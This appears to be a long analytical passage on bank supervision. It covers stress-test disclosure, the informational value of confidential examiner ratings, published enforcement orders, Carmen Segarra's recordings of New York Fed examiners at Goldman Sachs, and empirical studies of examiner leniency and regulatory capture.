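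### When disclosure helps and when it harms

Publishing results might improve supervision even if investors learned nothing from them. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, argue that a supervisor who must publish cannot conceal bad news about a bank. They think the 2009 US stress test succeeded largely because officials said in advance what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed. European supervisors published results from their own tests in 2010, but few people found them credible.

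They weigh this against four costs, including the risks of overreaction and less informative market prices. They also warn that managers may choose loans that look good in the test over loans that would earn more in the long run.

The fourth drawback of publication is that it can prevent banks from insuring one another. Goldstein and Sapra describe a model in which a bank suffers extra damage, such as a run, if its assets are worth less than a certain amount. Suppose four banks each need assets of $1 billion to avoid this damage, and only the regulator knows what each bank's assets are worth.

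| | Asset values | Average | Best policy in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | $1.3 billion, $1.1 billion, $0.9 billion, $0.8 billion | $1.025 billion | Publish nothing |
| Bad times | $1.2 billion, $1.1 billion, $0.7 billion, $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion | Identify only the weakest bank |

In good times the four banks can agree to share their gains and losses, which leaves each of them above $1 billion. But if the regulator publishes each bank's value, nobody will insure the two weak banks. In bad times the four banks together have too little for such an agreement to work. If the regulator reveals only which bank is weakest, the other three can insure one another because they average exactly $1 billion. If it publishes all four values, the $0.7 billion bank is left out too.

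The model assumes that banks do not know their own condition. If they do know it, strong banks are reluctant to share losses with weak ones, and the regulator has to reveal more to keep them participating. Even so, the model explains why publication may be sensible in a crisis but does harm in ordinary years. Goldstein and Sapra generally prefer publishing combined results for all banks. If supervisors do name a weak bank, they should announce at the same time how its weakness will be fixed.

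In June 2020, the Federal Reserve reported only combined results when it tested large banks against several possible courses of the COVID-19 recession. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure is the main point of a stress test and that withholding individual results would weaken its credibility. Combined figures can show that the banking system has enough capital, but they are little help to an investor who wants to know which bank to avoid.

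### Publishing the test itself

Goldstein and Sapra also advised supervisors not to give banks the full details of supervisory models, but in October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) published its models and its proposed scenarios for the following year. Trade groups representing large banks had sued it in December 2024, demanding more openness about a test that determines how much capital their members must hold. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that capital requirements should not escape public scrutiny, and acknowledged that the Board wanted to avoid litigation.

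The Board adopted the changes by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years, which should help to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements, according to Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

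Governor Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote. His most concrete worry, in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), is that banks will buy assets whose losses the models underestimate. Suppose the published model predicts a 4% loss on a type of loan in a recession, but a bank's own analysts expect 7%. The bank moves $10 billion into these loans from safer ones, for which the model and the analysts both predict a 4% loss. The test shows a $400 million loss before and after the switch, so the bank needs no more capital, although its analysts now expect a $700 million loss in a recession. If many banks do this, they will all hold the same risky loans.

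Barr also expects the comments to favor lower capital requirements, because banks will object to assumptions that raise their requirements and stay silent about those that lower them. He calculated that three of the proposed models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, equivalent to $115 billion. The Board replied that the changes as a whole would not materially alter requirements, since a new model of banks' income would largely offset the other three. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model relies on estimates from the banks.

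In February 2026, the Board left existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models before calculating new ones. Barr, who pointed to this as an early sign of delay, dissented because he preferred requirements based on the banks' current risks. The public showed little interest in at least one part of the process. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records five submissions.

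It is too early to measure how much banks will tailor themselves to the test. That risk is greater when an agency publishes its examiners' methods than when it publishes their findings. A bank that knows in advance how examiners will judge its loans can prepare for them, but it would learn much less about how to pass its own examination from a competitor's old report. An agency could publish its examiners' conclusions and still keep some of their tests unpredictable.

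### Whether secret ratings contain anything new

Publishing ratings would achieve little if investors already knew what examiners know. Several researchers have compared confidential ratings with market prices. Berger and Davies (1998) studied how bank shares performed after examinations whose results investors could not see. Downgrades appeared to contain bad news that had not yet reached the market, but upgrades did not contain comparable good news. A likely reason is that managers announce good news themselves, while it takes an examination to uncover bad news.

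DeYoung, Flannery, Lang and Sorescu (2001) studied the bonds of large banks. Bondholders have more reason than shareholders to worry about failure, since they gain little if a risky bet succeeds. The economists estimated the part of each examiner rating that public information could not explain, and found that it helped explain later movements in bond prices. Prices took several months to reflect what examiners had found.

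However, in a 2000 study that Peristiani and colleagues cite, Berger, Davies and Flannery found that ordinary examinations added little or nothing to market prices as a guide to how banks would perform. This result can be reconciled with the more favorable ones if an examiner's information is valuable when fresh but soon goes out of date. Ratings also measure something narrower than share prices do, because examiners care mainly about whether the bank will survive, while shareholders also care about profits. Examinations may also improve the information banks make public. Gunther and Moore (2003) found that banks understate their losses, especially in downturns, and that timely examinations help to uncover this.

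All this suggests that published ratings would give investors some bad news a few months sooner. The gain might be larger at small banks, which often have no traded shares or bonds and few analysts following them. The consultancy FedFin told Congress in 2001 that regulators should disclose CAMELS ratings, and repeated the advice during the 2009 stress test.

The studies cannot show that the ratings would stay as informative if they were published. Examiners produced them confidentially, which may have encouraged frankness. If publication made bankers tell examiners less, investors would see less informative ratings than the ones the researchers studied.

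### After enforcement orders became public

The 1989 law that made formal enforcement orders public is the closest thing to an experiment, because before then a bank could receive an order without its depositors knowing. The published orders often describe in some detail what is wrong with a bank that is still open.

Gilbert and Vaughan (2001) examined 87 such announcements by the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, comparing each bank's deposit growth and the interest it paid with those of similar banks. They found no unusual withdrawals and no sign that depositors demanded higher interest. This is evidence against the claim that bad news from a supervisor will generally start a run. It is equally evidence against the idea that depositors will discipline bad banks.

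Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) compared orders from before and after the change and found that uninsured deposits fell at banks under published orders, particularly at riskier banks and those that newspapers had written about. The two results are compatible because a study of all deposits could easily miss a fall in uninsured ones. If a bank with $950 million in insured deposits and $50 million in uninsured deposits lost a fifth of the uninsured money, its total deposits would fall by only 1%. Few of the banks in these studies depended on uninsured deposits as heavily as Silicon Valley Bank did.

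Kleymenova and Tomy's more striking finding is that regulators issued more orders once these were public, intervened sooner and relied more on problems that outsiders could also observe. One would expect this if secrecy had allowed them to be lenient. But the same 1989 law gave regulators stronger powers, and Congress passed it during the savings and loan crisis, when regulators faced many more failing institutions and pressure to be tough. Some of the increase would therefore have happened without publication. However, the change was larger in counties where more people read newspapers, which neither the new powers nor the crisis obviously explains.

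The orders also used more standard legal language and became harder to read. Relying on problems that outsiders can already see is not clearly an improvement, since examiners are there to find the ones outsiders can't. Publication may have made regulators quicker to act on bad loans that anyone could see in the accounts, but no better at questioning a risk model.

### Opening the files after a failure

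Outsiders learn most about examinations after a bank has failed. The inspector general reviews a failure that normally costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, and describes what examiners found and when. In April 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Federal Reserve went further and released its supervisory letters to the bank along with its own review. Readers could compare the dates and wording of the examiners' warnings with the bank's published accounts.

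Findings disclosed after a bank fails come too late to start a run on it, and a rule that limits disclosure to failed banks gives a healthy bank little reason to be less candid with examiners. A weak bank's managers might still hold back, because they know their answers could become evidence.

Failed banks are a very unrepresentative sample. Imagine 1,000 banks, of which 50 have examiners who are slow to act on a serious problem. Five of the 50 fail, and so do five of the other 950. Investigators review the ten failures and find slow examiners in half of them, although only 5% of all banks had slow examiners. They never see the files of the 45 banks that survived with equally slow examiners, so nobody can tell how common leniency is or how much it raises the risk of failure.

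Rescues distort the sample further. Tarullo points out that during the 2008 crisis the government generally saved large banks by arranging mergers, lending to them or injecting capital. Reviews after failures therefore revealed little about the supervisory teams dedicated to big banks.

Hindsight is a problem too, because supervisors have no agreed standard to be judged by. Tarullo warns against reading the three large failures of 2023 as an indictment of supervision as a whole, although he sees other grounds for concern. A fairer test would have an independent auditor read the files of both the failed banks and a random sample of surviving ones, without knowing which had later got into trouble.

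### Delayed and combined publication

Tarullo raises two objections to relying on publication to improve supervision. Publishing findings cannot reveal what examiners missed, and it may lead examiners to put less in writing and say more in conversation.

A single report doesn't show what the examiner left out, but many reports together can reveal a pattern of omissions. If banks that one regional office rated 2 went on to lose twice as much as similar banks that another office rated 2, the first office probably missed problems or let them pass. An agency could publish this comparison without naming any bank. It could also publish how long examiners typically wait between first criticizing a problem and issuing a formal order.

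The second objection is harder to answer. Enforcement orders used more standardized language after 1989, which suggests that officials write differently for a public audience. Examiners' private notes would presumably change more than these orders, which lawyers had always drafted. If examiners moved their criticism into conversation, the confidential record would also suffer, and superiors, inspectors general and the next team of examiners would have less to read. An agency could not easily enforce a rule that staff write down every criticism, because it would have trouble discovering the ones they only spoke.

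Combining figures reduces this risk, because an examiner has little to fear from an average that covers several hundred examiners. It also protects the banks if the figures cover enough of them. It works badly for the largest banks, where critics most fear capture, because each has its own dedicated team and any figure for that team describes a single bank. Even an anonymous count, such as one downgrade among the eight largest banks, could lead traders to guess which bank was downgraded and hurt several that had done nothing wrong.

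For those banks, delaying publication is more promising. The 25-year delay that the OCC and FDIC have proposed would mainly serve historians. With a five-year delay, most of the danger of a run would have passed, and many of the examiners would still be at work and could be asked to explain themselves. Some of the bankers would still be in their jobs too, and might therefore tell examiners less. No one has measured how much less, because no agency has tried it.

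## What the 2014 Goldman Sachs recordings showed about the New York Fed

Carmen Segarra, who worked on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's dedicated team at Goldman Sachs from November 2011 to May 2012, secretly recorded meetings with her colleagues and with Goldman's executives. The news organization ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014. The excerpts showed examiners who disliked some of what Goldman was doing but hesitated to confront the firm. The New York Fed had received a confidential warning about the same habit in 2009.

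### The Beim report

New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed had failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis. Beim had advised it once before, in 1997, when he suggested monitoring banks continuously instead of relying on a single year-end examination. In spring 2009 Dudley gave him a team of eight senior staff and permission to question anyone, on condition that the results stayed secret.

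Beim interviewed dozens of New York Fed employees and set out his findings in a 27-page report. Managers decided by consensus, and each layer of review tended to soften what an examiner had found. Examiners kept quiet because they feared making a mistake or contradicting their bosses. Some employees believed that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and so had been less thorough in looking for problems and less forceful in pressing for corrections. Specialists in particular risks complained that the "relationship managers," the examiners stationed at each bank, tried to control the specialists' access to it. Beim also learned that officials had discussed at length the risks building up before the crisis but had never decided what to do about them.

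In a footnote, Beim quoted a supervisor who had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. He says that senior officers asked him to delete the remark and that he refused.

Beim advised the New York Fed to hire expert examiners who would ask difficult questions, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities." He also recommended that annual evaluations reward employees for speaking up and contradicting their managers, and that senior officials lead the change themselves. Dudley thanked him for the report, but Beim says Dudley never contacted him about it again. In 2011 the commission that Congress created to investigate the financial crisis released the report among hundreds of other documents, and hardly anyone noticed.

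The report is good evidence of what employees thought but weaker evidence of how often deference changed a decision, because people looking back on a crisis may blame deference for mistakes that came from ignorance. Beim's team felt freer to be blunt because the report was supposed to stay internal, which supports the argument that officials write more frankly in private. But secrecy meant that for two years nobody outside the New York Fed could ask Dudley what he had done in response to the report.

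### An expert examiner at Goldman Sachs

In 2010 Congress gave the Federal Reserve more power over the largest financial firms, and the New York Fed began placing specialists inside them permanently. Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with regulations, started her first job as an examiner on October 31, 2011.

She answered to two sets of managers. Johnathon Kim supervised her as a specialist in legal and compliance risk. Michael Silva led the Goldman team of about 30 examiners, with Michael Koh as his deputy. Silva had worked at the New York Fed for about 20 years and had been chief of staff to its previous president, but had never examined a bank. The former relationship managers, renamed "business-line specialists," also worked under him.

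Segarra soon clashed with the business-line specialists. One wanted to change her minutes of a meeting with Goldman. Others objected when she used her experience at other banks to dispute their favorable view of Goldman's controls. She complained to Kim, who told her not to expect help from senior management. Specialists stationed at other banks had similar complaints, and one wondered who had the final say over recommendations.

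In February 2012, Kim praised Segarra's ability to spot problems but told her colleagues found her too abrasive. He advised her to sound less certain and to use "definitely" only when her colleagues agreed. Beim had recommended almost the opposite. Still, Kim's criticism had some basis, since Segarra sometimes interrupts people on the recordings, including her bosses.

Segarra worried that people would later dispute what had happened, so she bought a tiny recorder and captured about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

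### The Santander deal

On the afternoon of Friday, January 6, 2012, Goldman emailed the team about a deal with Banco Santander, a large Spanish bank. Spanish regulators had already approved the deal, which closed that Sunday.

European regulators were requiring banks to hold more capital at the time. Santander reduced the capital it needed by transferring some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them. Suppose a bank must have capital equal to 9% of its risk-weighted assets, but has only €8.8 billion against €100 billion. If it temporarily transfers €3 billion of those assets to another firm, its ratio rises from 8.8% to about 9.1% (8.8 ÷ 97) without any new capital.

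Silva told his team that Goldman would receive a $40 million fee and might make hundreds of millions more by trading with the shares. He considered the deal "legal but shady" because it would make Santander look healthier than it might be. He asked Goldman's executives why the bank *should* do such a deal, and they explained why it *could*. The New York Fed's general counsel then warned Silva against claiming powers the Federal Reserve did not have.

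Segarra thought Silva's question was too vague. She wanted to know whether Goldman had checked the parties to the deal, as the guidance on money laundering required. She also found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to tell the New York Fed the terms and get its "no objection." Silva was certain he had never given one, and he urged the team to look into every part of the deal. But when the team met with Goldman, an executive said the clause was for Goldman's own benefit and did not require it to seek approval, and the examiners moved on.

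After the meeting, a Federal Reserve lawyer praised Goldman's thoroughness. One examiner worried that too much pressure would discourage Goldman from volunteering similar information later, and he suggested telling the bank that the team's curiosity was not necessarily a criticism. Segarra took this as fear of upsetting Goldman. The examiner was also applying the candor argument for secrecy to his own behavior. An examiner who always protects a bank's willingness to talk will find it hard to act on what he learns from it. Goldman had volunteered the information, but only two days before the deal closed, and it was legally required to answer questions anyway.

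In the following weeks, the team considered sending Goldman a letter expressing concern without requiring anything. The recordings do not show whether it sent one. Segarra suggested that the lack of money-laundering checks might justify a stronger response, but her colleagues ignored her. Silva was satisfied that the questioning had made Goldman's executives "very, very nervous" and that they would think twice next time.

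The team had a respectable reason for restraint, since the deal appeared to be legal and Silva could not stop it just because he disliked it. The recordings reflect worse on how the team handled the questions where it might have had legal authority, because it seems to have spent most of its effort on a question where it had none.

### The standard for a conflict-of-interest policy

Segarra's main assignment was to determine whether Goldman had a comprehensive policy on conflicts of interest as of November 1, 2011. A bank has such a conflict when, for example, it advises a company on a sale while owning a stake in the buyer. The year before Segarra arrived, Goldman paid $550 million to settle with securities regulators in a case involving similar conflicts over a mortgage investment called Abacus.

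The standard came from SR 08-8, a 2008 letter from the Federal Reserve Board's supervision staff. In a court filing, the New York Fed's lawyer Gross (2013) quoted its advice that large, complex firms have a compliance policy that covers all employees and more detailed policies on the risks of each business. The letter also called for a framework for assessing, controlling, measuring, monitoring and reporting risks. According to a 2013 ProPublica article, a 2009 Federal Reserve review had found problems in how well the Fed was ensuring that banks followed the letter.

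Segarra and Silva relied on different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that Goldman fell short | Evidence that it had a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a policy for the whole firm? | In late 2011, executives told examiners that there was no single policy | The code of conduct on Goldman's website had a section on conflicts |
| Did Goldman define a conflict? | In April 2012, the executive in charge of conflicts said that it had no definition | Silva thought the code of conduct defined conflicts and prohibited them |
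| Did each division have a policy? | Two divisions dated their first policy to December 2011, after the cutoff, and another's policies were incomplete | A January 2011 report by Goldman summarized its approach in several businesses |
| Did the system work? | Goldman had no process for checking whether bankers' own investments created conflicts | A specialist group reviewed proposed deals before Goldman accepted them |

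Segarra also examined Goldman's conflict of interest in the $23 billion sale of the energy company El Paso to Kinder Morgan. Goldman had advised El Paso while owning a $4 billion stake in Kinder Morgan. Goldman told the examiners that it had separated the bankers working for each side, but Segarra found from its seating charts that some bankers on opposite sides had adjacent offices. She and her colleagues learned from news reports that Goldman's lead banker for El Paso personally owned $340,000 of Kinder Morgan shares. A Delaware judge had already criticized how Goldman and El Paso's leaders handled the conflicts.

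On March 21, 2012, Segarra presented her conclusion to the specialists examining nine other large banks. They agreed with her, according to Segarra and another examiner who was present. A summary of the meeting recommended lowering Goldman's grade for policies and procedures from "satisfactory" to "fair." Segarra says Silva and Koh did not object when she briefed them a week later.

The evidence supports Segarra's conclusion that Goldman's policies did not meet the Federal Reserve's standard. Two compliance experts who had worked as examiners told ProPublica that the code of conduct would not qualify. The 2011 report describes Goldman's procedures but also recommends improving them. But Segarra weakened her case by claiming in a May email that Goldman had no policy for the firm or any division, and probably never had. This was an overstatement, because she had received written policies from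 several divisions.

### The pressure to change her finding

Silva presented Segarra's finding to the Operating Committee, which oversees the supervision of large firms across the Federal Reserve System. He learned only afterward that Goldman had published material about conflicts on its website. He wrote to Segarra on May 13 that this raised serious questions about her judgment. But he thought examiners should point out any improvements Goldman's policy needed once they had finished checking it. Kim thought Segarra was trying to get ahead of the review process.

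Two days later, Silva and Koh met Segarra in Silva's office at Goldman, and she recorded the conversation. Silva told her to "come off the view" that Goldman had no policy. He asked why they could not say that it had the basic pieces of one but needed to improve it dramatically. In a part of the recording that PBS quoted, she offered to call it "a very poor policy," but added that professionally she could not agree. The New York Fed fired her on May 23. Silva told her it had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgment for everyone else's.

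By the end, both sides accepted that Goldman's policy was inadequate and were arguing about whether it counted as a policy. A finding that the policy needed dramatic improvement might have supported the same downgrade as a finding that Goldman had none. Outsiders cannot tell whether the New York Fed softened its criticism, because its official assessment of Goldman is confidential supervisory information.

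Segarra had told Silva that she would accept being overruled after she submitted her finding. Managers are entitled to overrule an examiner, and Gross cited a court decision confirming that the examiner in charge decides what goes into the report. If they overrule her openly, a later reviewer can read her finding and their reasons for rejecting it, but the reviewer may not learn of the disagreement if they persuade her to change the finding before she submits it.

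### The lawsuit and the Senate hearing

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Koh and Kim in October 2013, asking for damages and her job back. The New York Fed immediately asked the court to hide 67 paragraphs of her complaint and every document attached to it. Gross made the candor argument, accused her of stealing CSI and attached the guilty plea of a former assistant examiner who had kept confidential files in the 1990s. He also wrote that she had demanded more than $7 million to settle.

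At the hearing, the judge asked whether the bank examination privilege might give way because Segarra was alleging government malfeasance. Gross replied that so far these were only allegations. The judge refused to seal the complaint because it was already on many websites, and she did not decide whether the public had a right to read it. She told Segarra to ask permission before disclosing any more CSI.

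The court dismissed the case in April 2014. The law protects employees of banking agencies who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a possible violation of a "law or regulation." In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Ronnie Abrams held that SR 08-8 was neither, since it was advisory and had never been open to public comment. She also held that the law protects an employee who provides information, but not one who merely refuses to change a finding. She expressed no view on whether Goldman had followed SR 08-8.

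Examiners do not always treat such letters as optional. In September 2011, the Federal Reserve ordered Goldman to submit a compliance plan consistent with SR 08-8, although Abrams noted that even this order referred to the letter as "guidance." Bankers complain that they have to obey guidance as if it were law, but Segarra lost her case because it was not. An examiner who reports that a bank is ignoring guidance may therefore have no protection if her managers fire her for it.

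The day before the parties argued the motion to dismiss, Abrams told them that her husband, a law firm partner, was advising Goldman, and she offered to withdraw from the case. Segarra's lawyer turned down the offer, but a week after the argument asked for more information about the relationship. Abrams refused, suspecting that the lawyer expected to lose and so wanted a different judge.

The Second Circuit Court of Appeals agreed in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015) that Segarra had failed to state a valid claim. In a separate opinion, summarized in Justia's *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015), it held that she could not sue the three officials personally under the whistleblower law. No court decided why the New York Fed had fired her or whether she was right about Goldman.

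The New York Fed told ProPublica that it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance and that employees had several ways to raise concerns. Goldman said that it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that Silva's email showed Segarra was "just plain wrong." It added that she had interviewed unsuccessfully for jobs there three times. Segarra remembered four interviews and said she had applied to most of the big Wall Street banks. In an update to its article, ProPublica reported that Goldman changed its conflict-of-interest policy after the recordings came out. The timing suggests that publicity may have prompted a change that months of private supervision had not, although Goldman may already have been planning it.

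On November 21, 2014, Dudley testified before a Senate subcommittee. Some senators thought the recordings showed that the New York Fed was too close to the banks. Dudley disagreed, and compared a bank supervisor to a fire warden who keeps a building from burning down, rather than to a police officer. He also said that a committee had overruled Segarra's finding.

Committee review makes it harder for one friendly manager to protect a bank, but only if the committee hears the evidence on both sides. Segarra had offered to go through her evidence with anyone at the New York Fed, and by her account Silva and Koh did not respond. Beim had also warned that review by several layers of officials could weaken findings. A committee's decision therefore shows that Silva was not acting alone, but the decision could still have been wrong.

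### A former examiner at Goldman

In a separate case, confidential information leaked from the New York Fed to Goldman. Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, joined Goldman in July 2014 to help advise banks. One client was a bank he had supervised, although he was temporarily barred from working for it because of his old job. He obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the New York Fed and shared some of the information with people at Goldman.

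Goldman discovered this in autumn 2014, fired Bansal and his supervisor, and notified regulators. Bansal and his former colleague later pleaded guilty to misdemeanors. In October 2015 Goldman agreed to pay $50 million to New York State's Department of Financial Services. It also agreed that for three years it would not accept new consulting work that required the department's permission to use confidential information. The Federal Reserve fined Goldman another $36.3 million in August 2016.

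The leak shows that a former examiner's contacts can be valuable to a bank, which is one condition for capture through the prospect of future jobs, but it does not show that anyone supervised Goldman leniently. The stolen information concerned a client, and no evidence connects Bansal with the decisions about Segarra or Santander. The penalties were also substantial, although regulators imposed them after the recordings had embarrassed the New York Fed.

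### Capture, disagreement or a poor fit

The recordings contain clear examples of deference to Goldman. Examiners accepted the bank's explanation of the "no objection" clause and worried about offending it. Senior officials pressed a specialist to soften a finding that other specialists supported. Whether this deference was capture depends on whether Goldman's influence caused it.

Goldman had ties to the New York Fed. Dudley was a former Goldman partner, and one of his predecessors was a senior executive at the firm. But a Federal Reserve spokesman said that Dudley would not have been involved in the dismissal, and ProPublica wrote that Segarra had no evidence that Goldman was involved either. Neither of ProPublica's articles describes a favor or a job offer to anyone on the team. If this was capture, it was probably cultural, working through familiarity and respect.

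Silva does not fit that explanation well. He called Goldman's deal with Santander shady and complained on the recordings that Goldman's executives had not been "thinking as Americans" when they hesitated to help rescue Lehman Brothers in 2008. He let Segarra investigate for six months and took her finding to the Operating Committee. When he pressed her to change it, he said he was going to lose the entire case because she insisted that Goldman had no policy. He had already lost credibility with the New York Fed's lawyers by calling the Santander deal fraudulent. He may have wanted a milder finding because he thought his superiors would approve nothing stronger.

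Fear of another crisis may also have made him cautious. He told the team that he had been physically sick during the panic of 2008 and that the experience still influenced him. In December 2011, according to Segarra's notes, he worried that clients might abandon Goldman if they learned how badly it managed conflicts. An official with these fears might be lenient with any large bank, regardless of his opinion of its managers.

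The documents on Goldman's website gave Silva a real reason to doubt Segarra's broadest claim, so ordinary disagreement explains much of the argument about the policy. But it does not explain why he and Koh needed her to change her mind even though she had agreed to let them overrule her.

Segarra may also have been a poor fit for the New York Fed. She was blunt, and several colleagues complained about her. But a former colleague there described her to ProPublica as "a breath of fresh air," and three people who had worked with her at other firms praised her conduct. Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire people who would contradict their managers. If she was a poor fit because she contradicted hers, that is further evidence of the culture he described.

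The most likely explanation combines these. The New York Fed's preference for consensus and its lawyers' caution made it hard for anyone to press a strong criticism of Goldman, and Segarra's manner and overstatement made hers easier to dismiss. Goldman benefited, but it may not have had to do anything.

The recordings cannot establish how typical any of this was. Segarra worked at the New York Fed for about 29 weeks, so the 46 hours of recordings equal only about 4% of a full-time employee's working hours over that period. She decided what to record, and only she knew she was recording. Journalists then chose which excerpts to publish. The microphone could not pick up private conversations between Silva and his superiors, or any firmness other examiners showed when she was absent.

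The recordings also cannot separate Goldman's influence from the New York Fed's general caution, because that would require a comparison with other banks. The New York Fed could have made one, since Segarra's fellow specialists were examining nine other large banks under the same guidance at the same time. If their findings survived review while hers did not, Goldman's influence would be a more likely explanation, whereas softened findings at all ten banks would suggest that the New York Fed's own habits were responsible. The files needed for this comparison are confidential supervisory information.

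## How common leniency is, and whether capture explains it

Examiners differ widely in how strictly they grade banks, and they tend to be more lenient in good times than after a crisis. Economists have found little sign that examiners trade leniency for jobs. Cultural capture is harder to rule out, because nobody has measured it across many banks.

Many of the economists who study examiners work at the banking agencies, because outsiders cannot see the ratings. Tarullo notes that most of the broad studies come from people with this access. Without it, outsiders cannot check the results, and an agency might discourage research that would embarrass it. It is also hard to know what rating a bank deserved, so economists can compare one examiner with another more easily than they can tell whether examiners as a whole are too lenient.

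### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most healthy state-chartered banks. If state officials examine a bank this year, the FDIC or the Federal Reserve will normally do so 12 or 18 months later. Because they alternate on a schedule, federal examiners should not systematically find banks in worse condition than state examiners do. If federal examiners still give the same banks worse grades, the difference probably comes from the examiners.

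*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare CAMELS ratings from 1996 to 2010. If both groups had applied the same standard, each would have made about half the downgrades and half the upgrades.

| Type of state-chartered bank | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Federal Reserve System | 73% | 35% |
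| Other banks | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

Federal examiners also made 69% of the downgrades to a composite of 3 or worse. Because most examinations leave the rating unchanged, the average gap was only about a tenth of a grade. The gap was largest for Management, the component that leaves the most room for judgment.

The economists looked at what happened to the banks, because these figures do not show whether state examiners were too lenient or federal examiners too strict. The gap was wider in states where more banks failed, and where banks repaid less of the capital they had received from the government during the 2008 crisis. A bank was also more likely to get into trouble, falling to a composite of 4 or 5, if federal examiners had been harsher on it than state examiners had. A gap wider by one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, predicted a 40% higher likelihood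 of this. Lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners than under state examiners.

Federal examiners therefore seem to have noticed real problems that state examiners missed or excused. The economists acknowledge that they cannot prove the leniency caused the failures. They add that the best number of troubled banks is above zero, because useful lending involves some risk.

State examiners were more lenient than federal ones, especially when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about 50%. State officials may have feared that tougher grades would reduce local jobs and lending. The gap was narrower in states that spent more of their budget on training examiners or had more examiners with over five years' experience.

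The economists also tested for capture. States where more officials had been convicted of corruption did not have more lenient examiners. The economists then used online CVs to estimate how many of each state's examiners later took jobs in finance. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, states with more of these moves should have had more lenient examiners, but they had stricter ones.

This result deserves some caution. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier draft that industry capture could explain some of the differences. State regulators objected to the paper, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, and their association, CSBS, sent the economists comments (CSBS 2012). In the 2013 version, the economists found no support for capture. The job figures are averages for whole states, so a few examiners could have favored their future employers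 without affecting the average. Skilled examiners may also be both stricter and easier to employ.

The finding about experience counts slightly against cultural capture, which should make examiners more lenient as they get to know bankers. But a state examiner in this system sees a given bank only every two or three years, so she has much less chance to grow close to its managers than an examiner who works in the bank's offices every day.

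### Differences between individual examiners

Two examiners from the same agency may also grade a bank differently. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. They first predicted each rating from the bank's financial figures, its state and the date. If this method predicts a 2.1 and the examiner gives a 3, she may have learned something on site that the figures do not show, or she may be a harsh grader.

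When an examiner grades a bank more harshly than predicted, her grades at other banks help to show whether the cause is her own standards or hidden problems at that bank. The agencies rotate examiners among banks, so no examiner should keep getting the ones with hidden problems. If she grades more harshly than predicted almost everywhere, the cause is probably her own standards.

In the economists' simulations, a bank that would otherwise receive a 2 had a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse, and therefore extra supervision, because of who examined it. It had a 5.0% chance of getting a 1, and therefore less attention than usual, for the same reason.

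Which examiner a bank is assigned can affect it for years. When a tough examiner made a bank's rating one grade worse, the bank's capital ratio rose within a year by about 24% of the typical bank's ratio. Its lending also grew much more slowly.

Much of the disagreement came from how examiners combined the six component grades. On average they gave Management about half the weight, but individual examiners weighted the components differently. Their judgment added information, since the ratings predicted trouble better than a simple formula based on the bank's figures. But examiners who departed furthest from the formula predicted no better than their colleagues. A revised version, *Weighted Noise* (2024), reported that machine-learning models beat the ratings at some narrow forecasting tasks.

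These results show that leniency is common in the sense that many banks get an easier grade than another examiner would have given them. They provide little evidence about capture, which should bias grades in the banks' favor. The method measures each examiner against the average, so it cannot detect a bias that all examiners share. It also leaves out the largest banks, where examiners do not rotate regularly and where critics most fear capture.

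### Leniency in booms

A bias that all examiners share may become visible if it changes over time. Beyhaghi and three colleagues (2026) used confidential records on bank holding companies to study how strictness varies with the economy. According to Tarullo, they found that examiners become stricter after periods of stress and more permissive during expansions. This is poor timing, because many loans that fail in a recession were made in the preceding boom. Timothy Long, the OCC's chief examiner, said in 2009 that it is hard to tell people to stop lending when the economy is booming.

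This is compatible with the finding that state examiners are most lenient when unemployment is high, because that finding concerns the gap between state and federal examiners, while Beyhaghi and colleagues studied examiners' strictness over time. For example, in a boom, federal examiners might give a group of banks an average rating of 1.9 and state examiners might give them 1.8. If those averages rose to 2.6 and 2.3 after a crash, both groups would have become stricter, but the gap between them would have tripled.

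The cycle in examiners' strictness shows that leniency is widespread at certain times, but not that banks cause it. Banks may have more influence in a boom, when they are profitable and their executives are widely admired. But politicians and borrowers also want more lending then, and examiners may share the general optimism.

### Jobs after government

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for a banking regulator. They compared when these people left for private jobs with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was heavy, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs.

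The economists suggest that regulators learn complicated rules on the job and that banks pay for this knowledge. A bank that has just received an enforcement order, for example, may urgently need someone who knows how to comply with it. Regulators who expect to sell their expertise might prefer overly complicated rules, which would burden banks rather than favor them.

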